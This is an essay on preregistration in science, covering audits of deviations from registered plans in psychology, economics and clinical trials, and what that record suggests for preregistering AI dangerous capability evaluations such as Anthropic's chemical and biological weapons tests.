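# Preregistering Dangerous Capability Evaluations: What the Record of Preregistration in Science Suggests

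## Preregistration and dangerous capability evaluations explained

Preregistration means making a time-stamped record of a study's questions, methods and analysis before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers adopted it early for clinical trials, and many psychologists adopted it during the 2010s. Dangerous capability evaluations, a newer kind of study, test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as designing a biological weapon. AI companies usually run them on their own models shortly before release, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Hardly anyone has preregistered these evaluations, but scientists have preregistered many other studies, and some have measured how much it helped.

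### Why researchers began to register their plans

Researchers get publications, grants and jobs more easily with positive results, which show an effect or a relationship, than with negative ones. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) treat this as a potential conflict of interest, because positive results are also rarer than researchers would like.

Suppose twenty teams each test the same useless drug. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which means that data at least this extreme would turn up less than one time in twenty if the drug did nothing. On average, one of the twenty teams will get a significant result by luck. If that team publishes and the other nineteen don't, the only published study of the drug will wrongly suggest that it has an effect.

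A single team can produce the same error by analysing its data repeatedly until something is significant, which is usually called *p-hacking*. The Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research* lists some typical methods, such as leaving out certain subjects or measures, adding control variables after the fact, and trying different ways to transform the data. In an example from Nosek and colleagues, a researcher predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, and afterwards decides that the one that improved is the one that matters. If the treatment does nothing and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of the five comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With twenty outcomes it is 64 percent.

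*Researcher degrees of freedom* are the choices in running and analysing a study that a researcher can make after seeing data and that can change the result. A researcher can use them in good faith and while running only one test. They may look at the data and pick a sensible analysis, when different data would have led them to pick another sensible one. Nobody can then correct for the number of tests, because the researcher never ran the others.

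Researchers can also change their hypothesis after seeing the results. Psychologists call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It is easy to do sincerely, because people who know an outcome tend to feel that they would have predicted it. *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* describes an unusually clear case in 206 studies of diazepam (Valium), a drug that can both relieve anxiety and sedate. One common test puts a mouse in an open box and counts the squares it crosses. Some teams presented that count as a measure of anxiety and others as a measure of sedation, and their choice closely matched the effect they had found. If every team had used the count to measure anxiety, 66 of 151 studies would have had to report that diazepam failed to relieve it, and if every team had used it to measure sedation, the other 85 would have had to report that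 the drug failed to sedate. None of the 206 studies reported an effect that went against expectation. Some teams may have known from earlier work what their dose would do, but one would still expect some surprises in that many studies.

### From a registry entry to a registered report

All of this depends on readers not knowing what the researcher originally meant to do. Preregistration tells them, in more or less detail.

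A registry entry is the loosest form of preregistration and leaves most of the analysis unspecified. For a clinical trial, it is a public record on a site such as ClinicalTrials.gov that gives the treatment, the planned number of patients and the main outcome. The entry shows that the study exists, so others can notice if its results never appear. They can also see *outcome switching*, the reporting of a different main outcome from the one registered.

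A detailed analysis plan closes much of that gap by specifying which observations to exclude, how to combine measures, which test to run and when to stop collecting data. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* adds that the researcher must then report *all* of the planned analyses. To allow for surprises, Nosek and colleagues suggest registering a decision tree (if the data violate this assumption, use that test instead), or scrambling the data so that the researcher can check their general shape without learning the outcome. They also point out that a detailed plan can still be a bad one. For example, a researcher could register a series of exclusion rules and promise to stop at the first that gives p < 0.05, which would make the p-value meaningless even though readers would spot the trick.

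The strictest form of preregistration is the registered report, a journal article whose plan passes review before the results exist. Reviewers first assess the question, methods and analysis plan, and can ask for changes. If they are satisfied, the journal accepts the article in principle. The researcher then does the study and submits the full article for a second review, in which reviewers check that the study kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the evidence. They cannot reject the article for having uninteresting results. Like a registry entry or an analysis plan, a registered report makes selective reporting easier to see, but it also removes much of the motive, since publication does not depend on what the study finds.

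Studies still depart from their plans. Nosek and colleagues imagine a psychologist, Jolene, who registers an experiment with 100 infants, can recruit only 60, and finds that some of them fall asleep, which her plan did not cover. Any difference between her registered plan and what she did or reported is a *deviation*, and it is an *undisclosed deviation* if her article doesn't mention it. Readers can judge a deviation they know about, and Jolene's study is still worth more than one with no plan. She may also explore her data freely, as long as she labels those analyses as exploratory.

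### One evaluation, from threat model to release

Several AI developers have published a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. Each framework sets *capability thresholds* in advance, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of its members' practice, describes these capabilities as prespecified. How to judge whether a particular model has reached a threshold is much less settled.

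*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks dangerous capability evaluation into four steps: work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. A real evaluation involves more choices than this outline shows. Anthropic described one in its September 2026 *model report* for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model report, also called a system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to give test results. Anthropic published a successor report, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), in November.

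The threat model was the development of new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the company's "CB-2" threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the project would otherwise need. Even this wording can change between models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes. The update may be justified, but readers need the dates to tell whether the threshold changed before or after the relevant results came in.

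Nobody can test for this ability by having a team build a weapon, so Anthropic used proxies. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated how useful it was. The company also lists uplift trials. An *uplift study* compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. One of the automated tests was an RNA design task from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The model gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed laboratory measurement, and must predict the scores of further sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018 Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, so the model's results can be compared with theirs. A developer can also change which tests belong in the set after seeing the scores. In the same model report, Anthropic announced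 that it would retire a different biology test because it doubted that the scores were good evidence of whether the designs would work. That is a respectable reason, but Anthropic gave it after several models had taken the test.

*Elicitation*, which comes next, means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a two-hour budget for using tools, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and ran the RNA task eight times. In a second set-up, it added 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of an older model's attempts. The model did better on every measure, but Anthropic did not compare these scores with the human ones, because the people had no such reports to learn from.

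Perhaps the most consequential choice is how hard evaluators try to draw out what a model can do. If they fail to draw it out, as Barnett and Thiergart warn, they get a *false negative*, wrongly concluding that the model lacks a capability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, raises this worry about the RNA task. It prices a million tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. (Two to three hours at those wages would cost six to fifteen times as much as the tokens.) Money may be the wrong measure, since the time limits were about equal. But a developer can always rerun a test with a bigger budget, and the first score will affect how much it wants to do so.

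The evaluator then has to turn the model's output into a number. For the RNA task, Anthropic used a prediction score, which measures how well the model's ranking of the sequences matches the true one, and a design score, which is the measured quality of the model's best new sequence. Before Claude Mythos 5, it reported only these two scores. It later began reporting two more measures, prediction on the top 5 percent of sequences and the median quality of all the designs, because it found that they separated recent models better. Anthropic disclosed this and kept the original scores for the comparison with humans. If it had switched that comparison to the new measures without disclosing it, this would have been outcome switching.

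The comparison used two human benchmarks, the 75th percentile of the participants and the best participant. To pass a benchmark, the model's *mean* score over its eight runs had to exceed it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both scores. One of the eight runs also beat the best human at prediction. A developer that could choose between the mean and the best run after seeing all eight could report either of two quite different results.

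None of this settled whether the model had crossed CB-2. Anthropic regards the RNA task as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", and treats a second automated test for the same threshold the same way. Mythos 5.1 passed the benchmark on both. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take an expert to catch. Biologists gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale where 4 means a world-leading expert, and no expert gave it a 4. Of three chemists, two rated it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

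Other evidence pointed the other way. In an exercise on protecting crops from an imaginary engineered pathogen, biologists worked in teams with people skilled at using language models, and the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Somebody had to weigh all this evidence after seeing every result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the verdict but objects that it relies on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no outside party checked it. A developer could at least decide beforehand which tests count. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations it used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", but this division constrains the company only if the company makes it before seeing the scores.

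The last step is the release decision. Anthropic released the model but restricted access to its more sensitive biology abilities, even though it had judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

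The model under test can also change during this period. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an outside tester's timeline: access on October 26, first findings on October 30, updated versions on November 6, final report on November 13, and public release on November 17. SecureBio found that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Testing ought to work this way, and SecureBio reported both results, but a reader who saw only the second would get a more favorable picture of the model.

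### Which result people hope for

Unlike most scientists, who hope to find an effect, a developer testing a model for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find none. This is because, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, the working assumption is that a model that fails the proxy tasks is safe to deploy.

So the same freedom pushes in the opposite direction. A psychologist who wants a positive result has to try more analyses, while a developer who wants a negative one only has to try less hard, with fewer attempts, a smaller budget or clumsier prompts. If a model can do a dangerous task one time in ten, a single attempt will fail 90 percent of the time, eight independent attempts will all fail 43 percent of the time, and thirty will all fail about 4 percent of the time. A small, weak study therefore makes the developer's hoped-for result more likely and the psychologist's less likely. A plan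 can guard against this with an *equivalence test*, a statistical test that must show an effect is below a stated limit, so that weak data cannot count as evidence of safety.

The contrast isn't absolute. Anthropic treats its recent models as if they had crossed a lower threshold, for help with known weapons, though it doesn't claim to be sure they have. Once the safeguards are in place, it has less to lose from a bad result. Developers also want to show what their models can do. The same model report includes life-science benchmarks, such as protein design, where a high score reflects well on the model.

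We can judge whether registration would help here by what it has done elsewhere. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations in psychology, describes perfect adherence to registered plans as the exception and says researchers mostly either don't disclose their deviations or do so unsystematically. As for whether registration changes results, Nosek and colleagues, who advocate it, conceded in 2017 that the case was strong in theory but still had little experimental evidence. Successful registration would mean fewer positive results in most of science, but more of them in dangerous capability evaluations if developers now test too gently.

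## Audits comparing registered plans with published papers

Readers learn from a preregistration what a researcher meant to do only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. Most readers don't have time for this, so a few teams have done it for batches of studies. In most of these audits, more than half of the papers departed from their plans somewhere, and the authors usually hadn't mentioned all the departures. The percentages differ a lot, partly because the teams counted different things.

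### How an audit works

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, audited the first articles to carry a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. Authors earned the badge by declaring that their plan was permanently available in a public repository, and nobody reviewed the plans. Between February 2015 and November 2017, the journal published 23 such articles, with 38 plans in total.

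The auditors first had to pair each study with its plan, which was difficult in some cases. One link led to a project page covering several studies, where some files had the wrong study number and others said only "study X". Another article had so many versions and partial updates of its plans that the auditors couldn't tell which were final. They excluded four plans for reasons like these, and seven more that lacked something basic, most often the statistical analysis. That left 27 plans from 16 articles.

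For each of the 27, two auditors independently compared plan and paper on six elements: the research question or hypothesis, the variables, the sample size, the rules for excluding data, the procedure and the analysis. They then discussed their disagreements. The auditors sometimes had to work out whether different terms meant the same thing. A plan might list "one-sample *t*-tests" where the paper had "paired *t*-tests", which can be the same calculation, since a paired test is a one-sample test on the differences within each pair. If plan and paper were compatible but one was more specific, the auditors gave the authors the benefit of the doubt and recorded no deviation.

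When they found a deviation, they searched for any mention of it in the article, its notes and supplements, and the disclosure form that authors had filled in for the badge. They counted an element as disclosed only if the authors had mentioned every deviation in it, so a researcher who added two exclusion rules and reported only one still had an undisclosed deviation. Analyses clearly labelled as exploratory didn't count against the authors.

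The auditors then sent their codings to the papers' authors. Nineteen of the 23 replied, and their comments led the auditors to change 14 of 162 codings. The two sides still disagreed on eight codings.

Two of the 27 studies matched their plans on all six elements. One more deviated but disclosed every deviation. The other 24 (89 percent) had at least one undisclosed deviation, and nine of those disclosed none of their deviations. Eleven studies missed their planned sample size, usually by a little, and six of them disclosed it. Studies disclosed changes to the rest of the method less often. Seventeen changed their exclusion rules and 18 changed their analysis, and only five in each group disclosed all the changes. Disclosing a change of statistical model is more important because it can easily alter a result, whereas an extra participant or two rarely will.

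### Audits in other fields and larger samples

The largest audit of whole plans is also from psychology. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 plans with their papers. The papers came from 40 journals and had all won a badge or a prize for preregistering between 2017 and 2020, according to *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, a summary of the project by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues. Undisclosed deviations were frequent, especially in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. Researchers kept more closely to their plans for measuring variables.

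*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023), also led by Van den Akker, examined only the hypotheses in 459 registered studies. More than half of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis, and more than half added at least one unregistered hypothesis. In 18 percent, the researchers changed the direction of a predicted effect. Replications had fewer of these changes, presumably because the original study largely settles the hypothesis.

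Badge and prize winners may not be typical. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by starting from every psychology meta-analysis published in 2021. (A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of earlier studies.) Researchers had registered 382 of the 1,403, and the auditors drew 100 of the registered ones at random. They checked 23 decisions in each and sorted deviations into omissions (in the plan but not the paper), additions (in the paper but not the plan) and modifications. In one modification, the authors had planned to look for signs of missing unpublished studies with a method called "trim and fill" but used a different test in the paper.

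All 100 meta-analyses deviated from their registered plans. The median number of deviations was nine, and the median number of undisclosed deviations was eight. Authors disclosed only about a quarter of the changes to their criteria for including studies, which was the highest rate for any type of change.

The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes how Peter Clayson's team audited research using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The team found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, 92 of which had led to papers. Only 15 of the 92 papers fully matched their plans on eight elements. The average paper matched 60 percent of its registered plan.

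Two smaller audits covered autism and gambling research. Poole, Linden and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, applied Claesen and colleagues' method to 14 studies. One study matched its plan, three disclosed all their deviations, and ten left at least one undisclosed. Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration specificity and adherence*, found undisclosed deviations in 13 of 20 gambling studies.

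Economists and political scientists call their plans pre-analysis plans. In *Pre-Analysis Plans*, Ofosu and Posner (2023) studied 195 of them from 2011 to 2016, 93 of which had resulting papers. More than a third of the papers left out a registered hypothesis, and 18 percent tested an unregistered one, though the two groups may overlap. Claesen and colleagues report that researchers did not disclose the unregistered hypotheses in 82 percent of those cases. Heirene and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, add that 19 percent of papers changed the statistical model and that only one of them disclosed the change. Audits of clinical trials go back further and have mostly documented outcome switching.

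| Audit | Plans with papers | What counted as a deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claesen and colleagues, psychology | 27 | A clear mismatch on any of 6 elements; vague plans got the benefit of the doubt | 25 deviated, 24 with an undisclosed deviation |
| Van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | 300 | An inconsistency in the variables, data collection, exclusions or analysis, among other parts | Undisclosed deviations "frequent" |
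| *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* | 459 | A hypothesis left out, added, changed in direction, or moved between primary and secondary | 52% left one out, 57% added one, 18% changed a direction (the percentages have different bases) |
| Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues, psychology meta-analyses | 100 | Any omission, addition or modification among 23 decisions | All deviated; median 9 deviations, 8 undisclosed |
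| Clayson's team, EEG, in The Transmitter | 92 | Anything short of a full match on 8 elements | 77 deviated |
| Poole and colleagues, autism | 14 | As in Claesen and colleagues | 13 deviated, 10 with an undisclosed deviation |
| Heirene and colleagues, gambling | 20 | An undeclared mismatch on any question in a long checklist; unclear cases kept separate | 13 had an undeclared deviation |
| Ofosu and Posner, economics and political science | 93 | A registered hypothesis missing from the paper, or an unregistered one in it | Over a third left one out, 18% added one |

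It would be a mistake to rank the fields by these results. For one thing, a longer checklist gives authors more chances to slip. Suppose that researchers follow their plans on any given element 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. With six elements, 53 percent of papers would have a clean record (0.9⁶). With 23 elements, only 9 percent would. So the fact that every meta-analysis deviated doesn't show that meta-analysts are worse than the early badge winners. In fact the median meta-analysis deviated on 9 of 23 decisions, or 39 percent, while 63 percent of the badge winners deviated on exclusion rules and 67 percent on the analysis. (Those were two of the badge winners' three worst elements, so this comparison isn't quite fair either.)

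The teams also differed in how they treated details the plan left out. If a plan doesn't specify how to look for missing unpublished studies and the authors then look for them, Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues count this as an addition. That is reasonable, because the authors could have chosen their method after seeing the data. As a result, though, a plan with little detail produces more deviations in their audit, whereas in other audits it often produces fewer.

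Claesen and colleagues studied people who were mostly new to preregistration, which left open whether researchers improve with practice. Van den Akker and colleagues, with 300 pairs of plans and papers, found no change over time in how detailed the plans were or how well the papers matched them. In the gambling audit, all three studies registered in 2017 had undisclosed deviations, as did four of the eight registered in 2019 and two of the three from 2020, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

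### Plans too vague to break

Researchers can easily keep to a plan that commits them to very little. Claesen and colleagues examined a study whose preregistration specified a regression, a model that predicts an outcome from several other variables, and listed possible predictors without saying which would be included. The published model was compatible with this plan, so the auditors recorded no deviation. But if the list had five predictors, for example, 31 different models with one or more predictors would have matched the plan, not counting models with interactions between predictors.

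Heirene and colleagues compared 20 studies with their plans by asking 26 questions about each, which gave 520 answers. In 194 cases the paper matched the plan. In 45 it deviated, and the researchers had declared 13 of those deviations. Another 70 questions didn't apply. For the other 211, or 41 percent of the total, the auditors couldn't tell whether the researchers had deviated, mostly because the plan was too vague. They could judge how researchers dealt with outliers (extreme values that can distort a result) in only two of the 20 studies, and they found no undeclared deviations in those two.

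Other auditors dropped the vaguest plans before comparing the rest with the published papers. Poole and colleagues sampled 31 studies and had to set aside 14 for lack of basic detail. Ten of the 14 were trials of treatments, mostly registered on sites that don't ask for an analysis plan. Heirene and colleagues report that only about half of the 195 plans in Ofosu and Posner's sample gave enough detail on the hypotheses, the main outcomes, the treatments or other explanatory variables, and the statistical model. Claesen's and Poole's teams left the plans they dropped for vagueness out of their deviation rates, although one could argue that those plans had failed more completely than the others.

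*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* provides a scale for scoring how specific a plan is, from 0, for a plan that doesn't address a given research choice, to 3, for one that settles it and rules out any alternative. Heirene and colleagues applied the scale to 53 gambling plans, including some without papers, which averaged 0.97. A comparison group of 52 plans from various fields averaged 0.78. The scale is strict, since a 3 usually requires an explicit promise not to do anything else, which many researchers would think unnecessary to state. But even if we treat 2 as full marks, the average plan got less than half. The 17 gambling plans that Heirene's team had written themselves averaged only 1.27, despite the team's commitment to open research. High scores are possible with effort, since one plan that two of them had designed to do well on this scale got 2.64.

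In van den Akker's dissertation, *Preregistration in psychology past present and prospects* (2024), the gaps were largest for the statistical model and for how the researchers would draw conclusions from their results. Gaps there matter because if a plan describes the experiment carefully but doesn't say what result would support the hypothesis, it leaves open the decision readers care about most.

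Researchers disagree somewhat about how much detail preregistration templates should ask for. Van den Akker and colleagues found that more comprehensive templates led to plans that another researcher could more easily carry out. In the Data Colada blog post *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique*, Simonsohn (2024) disputed the study's conclusions, which relied on subjective ratings of how informative each plan was. He also argued that a plan is only useful if people read it alongside the paper, and that people seldom read long documents. The auditors' own plan was 6,247 words long. In *Response to Colada 120*, van den Akker defended the study's other contributions, such as its evidence on which deviations are common and how often researchers discuss them.

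I think the two sides are less far apart than they look, because a short plan can still be exact.

One team in Claesen and colleagues' sample registered that it would stop recruiting children once 80 had passed a check on whether the experiment had worked. This rule took only two sentences to state, and it was precise enough that the difference was obvious when the team ended up with 81 children. The team disclosed the difference and explained that it had recruited the extra child by mistake.

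AI developers could easily write plans with the same weakness. Almost any amount of effort would satisfy a promise to test a model with "appropriate elicitation", but an outsider could check a promise of eight runs with a million tokens each.

### Why researchers deviate

Deviations often have ordinary explanations. When Claesen and colleagues asked authors about theirs, some said reviewers had suggested the change. Others had made mistakes in the plan, such as typing errors. Many said they hadn't really deviated, and had just left out details that seemed too obvious to mention. Several, for example, regarded removing duplicate internet addresses from an online survey as standard practice, so they mentioned it in the plan or the paper but not both. One author explained that online recruitment services always supply slightly more participants than researchers ask for.

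Clayson explains the EEG results similarly, saying that researchers are short of time and probably don't bother to report small changes they expect to make no difference.

Some deviations make a study better. One team in Claesen and colleagues' sample had planned to analyze two outcomes together but analyzed them separately, explaining that the outcomes were barely correlated and that separate analyses tested its competing hypotheses more directly. If a plan contains a statistical error, following it would be worse than departing from it. The Association for Psychological Science writes in *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* that nobody intended preregistration to lock scientists into a plan irreversibly.

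The auditors also deviated from their own plans. Heirene and colleagues had planned to search for gambling studies at most twice, but after two searches they had 49 plans and needed 53, so they searched again. They had also planned to use tests that could detect a difference only in the direction they predicted, but after seeing differences in both directions, they switched to tests that could detect either. They disclosed these changes and warned that the switch may have raised their risk of false positives. Poole and colleagues stopped sampling treatment trials once they saw that most of the trial plans had too little detail to assess. They disclosed this too, so readers can infer that the 14 studies in the final audit come disproportionately from the better-documented part of the field.

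One can fairly object that a raw count of deviations is a poor measure of how bad the problem is. Claesen and colleagues gave testing one child more than the planned 80 the same weight as using a new statistical model, and they list this as a limitation. But the objection does much less to excuse undisclosed deviations. Researchers may be right that a change was harmless, but they have the most to gain from thinking so, and readers who don't know about the change can't check.

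Checking whether unregistered exclusions affect the results need not be difficult. Another team in the same sample excluded eight participants under a registered rule and four more who clearly hadn't followed the instructions. It needed only a couple of sentences to report the two groups separately and say that including the four didn't change any of the results. Reporting this check would have been even more important if the results had changed.

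### Intent and bias

These audits do not show that researchers hide deviations on purpose, and Claesen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that they do. A researcher who changed the analysis to get a significant result and one who changed it because a reviewer asked would look the same in an audit if neither mentioned the change. We also cannot tell from a deviation alone whether it affected the result. To find out, somebody would have to run both the planned and the published analysis and compare them. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues suggest this as a next step for meta-analyses but did not do it.

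*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* has the most direct evidence on bias. If researchers add hypotheses to make use of lucky findings, the added hypotheses should be significant more often than those kept unchanged from the plan. The auditors expected this pattern for both added and changed hypotheses, but did not find sufficient evidence of it for either. This counts somewhat against the most cynical reading of the audits, though it doesn't rule out bias, since a study can miss a difference that exists. One would most expect to find disappointing results among the omitted hypotheses, but the study probably lacked the statistical power to detect a difference there.

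The abstract nevertheless describes a "substantial bias" in how people select and present hypotheses. That is fair if it means that the published hypotheses differ systematically from the registered ones, but the evidence doesn't establish a bias towards positive results. (Van den Akker's team has also compared 193 registered studies with similar unregistered ones, but that comparison tests the effect of registration, not of deviations.) For dangerous capability evaluations, an auditor would want to know whether deviations tended to *lower* a model's score, which none of these studies could test.

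Auditors have some trouble agreeing on what counts as a deviation. Poole and colleagues measured agreement between their coders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They got 0.58, which they call moderate. In the audit of meta-analyses, coders agreed between 76 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the question. Errors of this size could shift the rates somewhat, but they could hardly turn 24 studies out of 27 into a small minority.

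A more worrying possibility is that some plans match their papers because the researchers wrote or edited them afterwards. Poole and colleagues noticed that researchers had uploaded five of the plans they sampled retrospectively, and neither of their scoring tools checked for this. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues found more than one version of the plan for 62 of their 100 meta-analyses, and in 35 of those the researchers had updated the plan after finishing the study or submitting it to a journal. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues ignored these late versions and used the last one from before the data analysis. They acknowledge that they would still have missed a deviation if researchers had departed from the plan and revised it to match before analysing the data.

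Audits of this kind also miss any study that never led to a paper. When Clayson's team looked, 293 of the 385 EEG registrations had no paper, and neither did 102 of Ofosu and Posner's 195 plans. Some of those studies were presumably still under way, and others may never have started, but some may have produced results that nobody wanted to publish. Heirene and colleagues also found a published article whose author had registered three studies but reported only two. The author told them that reviewers of the original study had asked for more experiments, but didn't explain why that study was missing from the article. Emily Jones, a neuroscientist at Birkbeck, University of London, who was not involved in the EEG audit, suggests in The Transmitter that researchers who get a null result and don't write it up should at least add it to the registration.

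## Clinical trials, where registration is widely required

Drug trials are the closest parallel in science to dangerous capability evaluations, because a company with a product to sell often pays for them and a wrong answer can hurt people. Registration also has much stronger backing in medicine than in psychology. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring that trials be registered before they start in order to be considered for publication. Thousands of journals now claim to follow that rule. A 2007 US law also requires those responsible for many trials to post their results. If public registries and formal rules were enough to keep researchers to their plans, we would expect to see that in drug trials.

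### Changed outcomes

A trial usually has one or two *primary outcomes*, the measures used to judge whether it succeeded, and a longer list of secondary ones. The TARG Meta-Research Group pooled 89 audits covering almost 7,000 studies, nearly all of them medical, in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review in BMJ Open. The group estimates that 29 to 37 percent of studies have at least one discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes, and that 50 to 75 percent have at least one for secondary outcomes.

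Those ranges express uncertainty about the average. Individual audits vary far more, and the group expects the next one to find a primary-outcome discrepancy in 10 to 68 percent of studies. It tested several possible explanations for this variation, including the field, the year of the audit and the version of the registry entry, but found no clear one. The lack of a trend by year is discouraging because the audits ran up to 2019, when the journals' rule was fourteen years old.

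A discrepancy between registered and published outcomes can be small, or large enough to amount to a different study. One eye trial in the review registered visual acuity at six months as its primary outcome but published the number of people who became short-sighted over three years.

Most audits also leave out trials that never gave a clear commitment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, started with 559 published trials. Four were unregistered, 92 were registered only after the study was finished, and 74 had a missing or unclear primary outcome in the registry. Of the remaining 389, 130 (33 percent) had changed a primary outcome. So only 259 of the 559, or 46 percent, had registered a clear primary outcome in time and then published it unchanged. A more recent audit of gastroenterology trials, *Discrepancies between pre-specified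 and reported primary outcomes*, found major discrepancies in 76 of 285, or 27 percent. The most common was a change in when researchers measured the outcome.

The TARG review estimates that only 4 to 19 percent of studies with a changed outcome disclosed a change. The reviewers had hoped to pool undisclosed deviations separately, but couldn't because 57 of the 89 audits didn't report whether researchers had disclosed them.

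It is harder to say how much the changes bias the results. Where auditors could judge the direction, 49 to 66 percent of the discrepancies favoured statistically significant results. But in the seven audits that made the comparison, studies with a discrepancy were no more likely than others to have significant results, and possibly a little less likely. Auditors usually can't see results for outcomes that researchers dropped, so they may be missing the worst cases.

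The review also found that studies with industry funding were 9 to 39 percent less likely to have an outcome discrepancy than studies without it. Companies may have more staff to keep the paperwork in order, or they may be more careful because a regulator will read their protocols. Either way, a commercial motive doesn't necessarily lead to worse adherence than an academic one.

### Telling the journals

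Auditors usually publish their percentages years later and leave the individual papers uncorrected, but the COMPare project, run from Oxford, tried to correct them. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes after a trial begins, provided that they report the change in the paper and explain why they made it.

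For each trial, the team looked for a protocol from before the trial began, and used the registry entry if it couldn't find one. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the paper and its appendices for each of them, a second checked the work, and a senior clinician then repeated it. The team counted a changed outcome as correct if the paper disclosed the change. Assessing each trial took between one and seven hours.

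The papers correctly reported 74 of the trials' 97 planned primary outcomes. For 13 of the 67 trials, they left out at least one primary outcome altogether. They reported 55 percent of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring them as new.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, out of 67, that fell short of CONSORT. To give editors few grounds for refusal, it kept to each journal's word limit and deadline, described only the discrepancies, and did not comment on motives. The journals published 23 of the letters.

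| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Secondary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

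The BMJ published its two letters only as online comments, though it also issued a formal correction to one trial. The Lancet took 150 days on average to publish letters. The New England Journal rejected every letter, yet its trials had the best record on primary outcomes and added the fewest new ones. Its trials were also the most likely to have a public protocol (19 of 22). Five journals are too few to show whether open protocols caused the better reporting, but the pattern is consistent with that.

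The editors gave various reasons for refusing. JAMA and the New England Journal said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, yet they printed new ones. JAMA considered errors in a registry entry mainly a problem for the registry's staff. The New England Journal said interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol themselves, though this could take up to seven hours. Editors at the Annals wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", and that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be badly chosen. This is true, but CONSORT already allows outcomes to be changed, and COMPare was asking only for the changes to be disclosed.

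Journal editors can make mistakes even when they check whether a planned outcome was reported. In a trial of a hepatitis C drug, the researchers had planned to report whether patients were free of the virus four weeks after treatment ended. COMPare listed this result as missing. The New England Journal's editors replied that it was in a table, but the table gave the figure for the fourth week of treatment.

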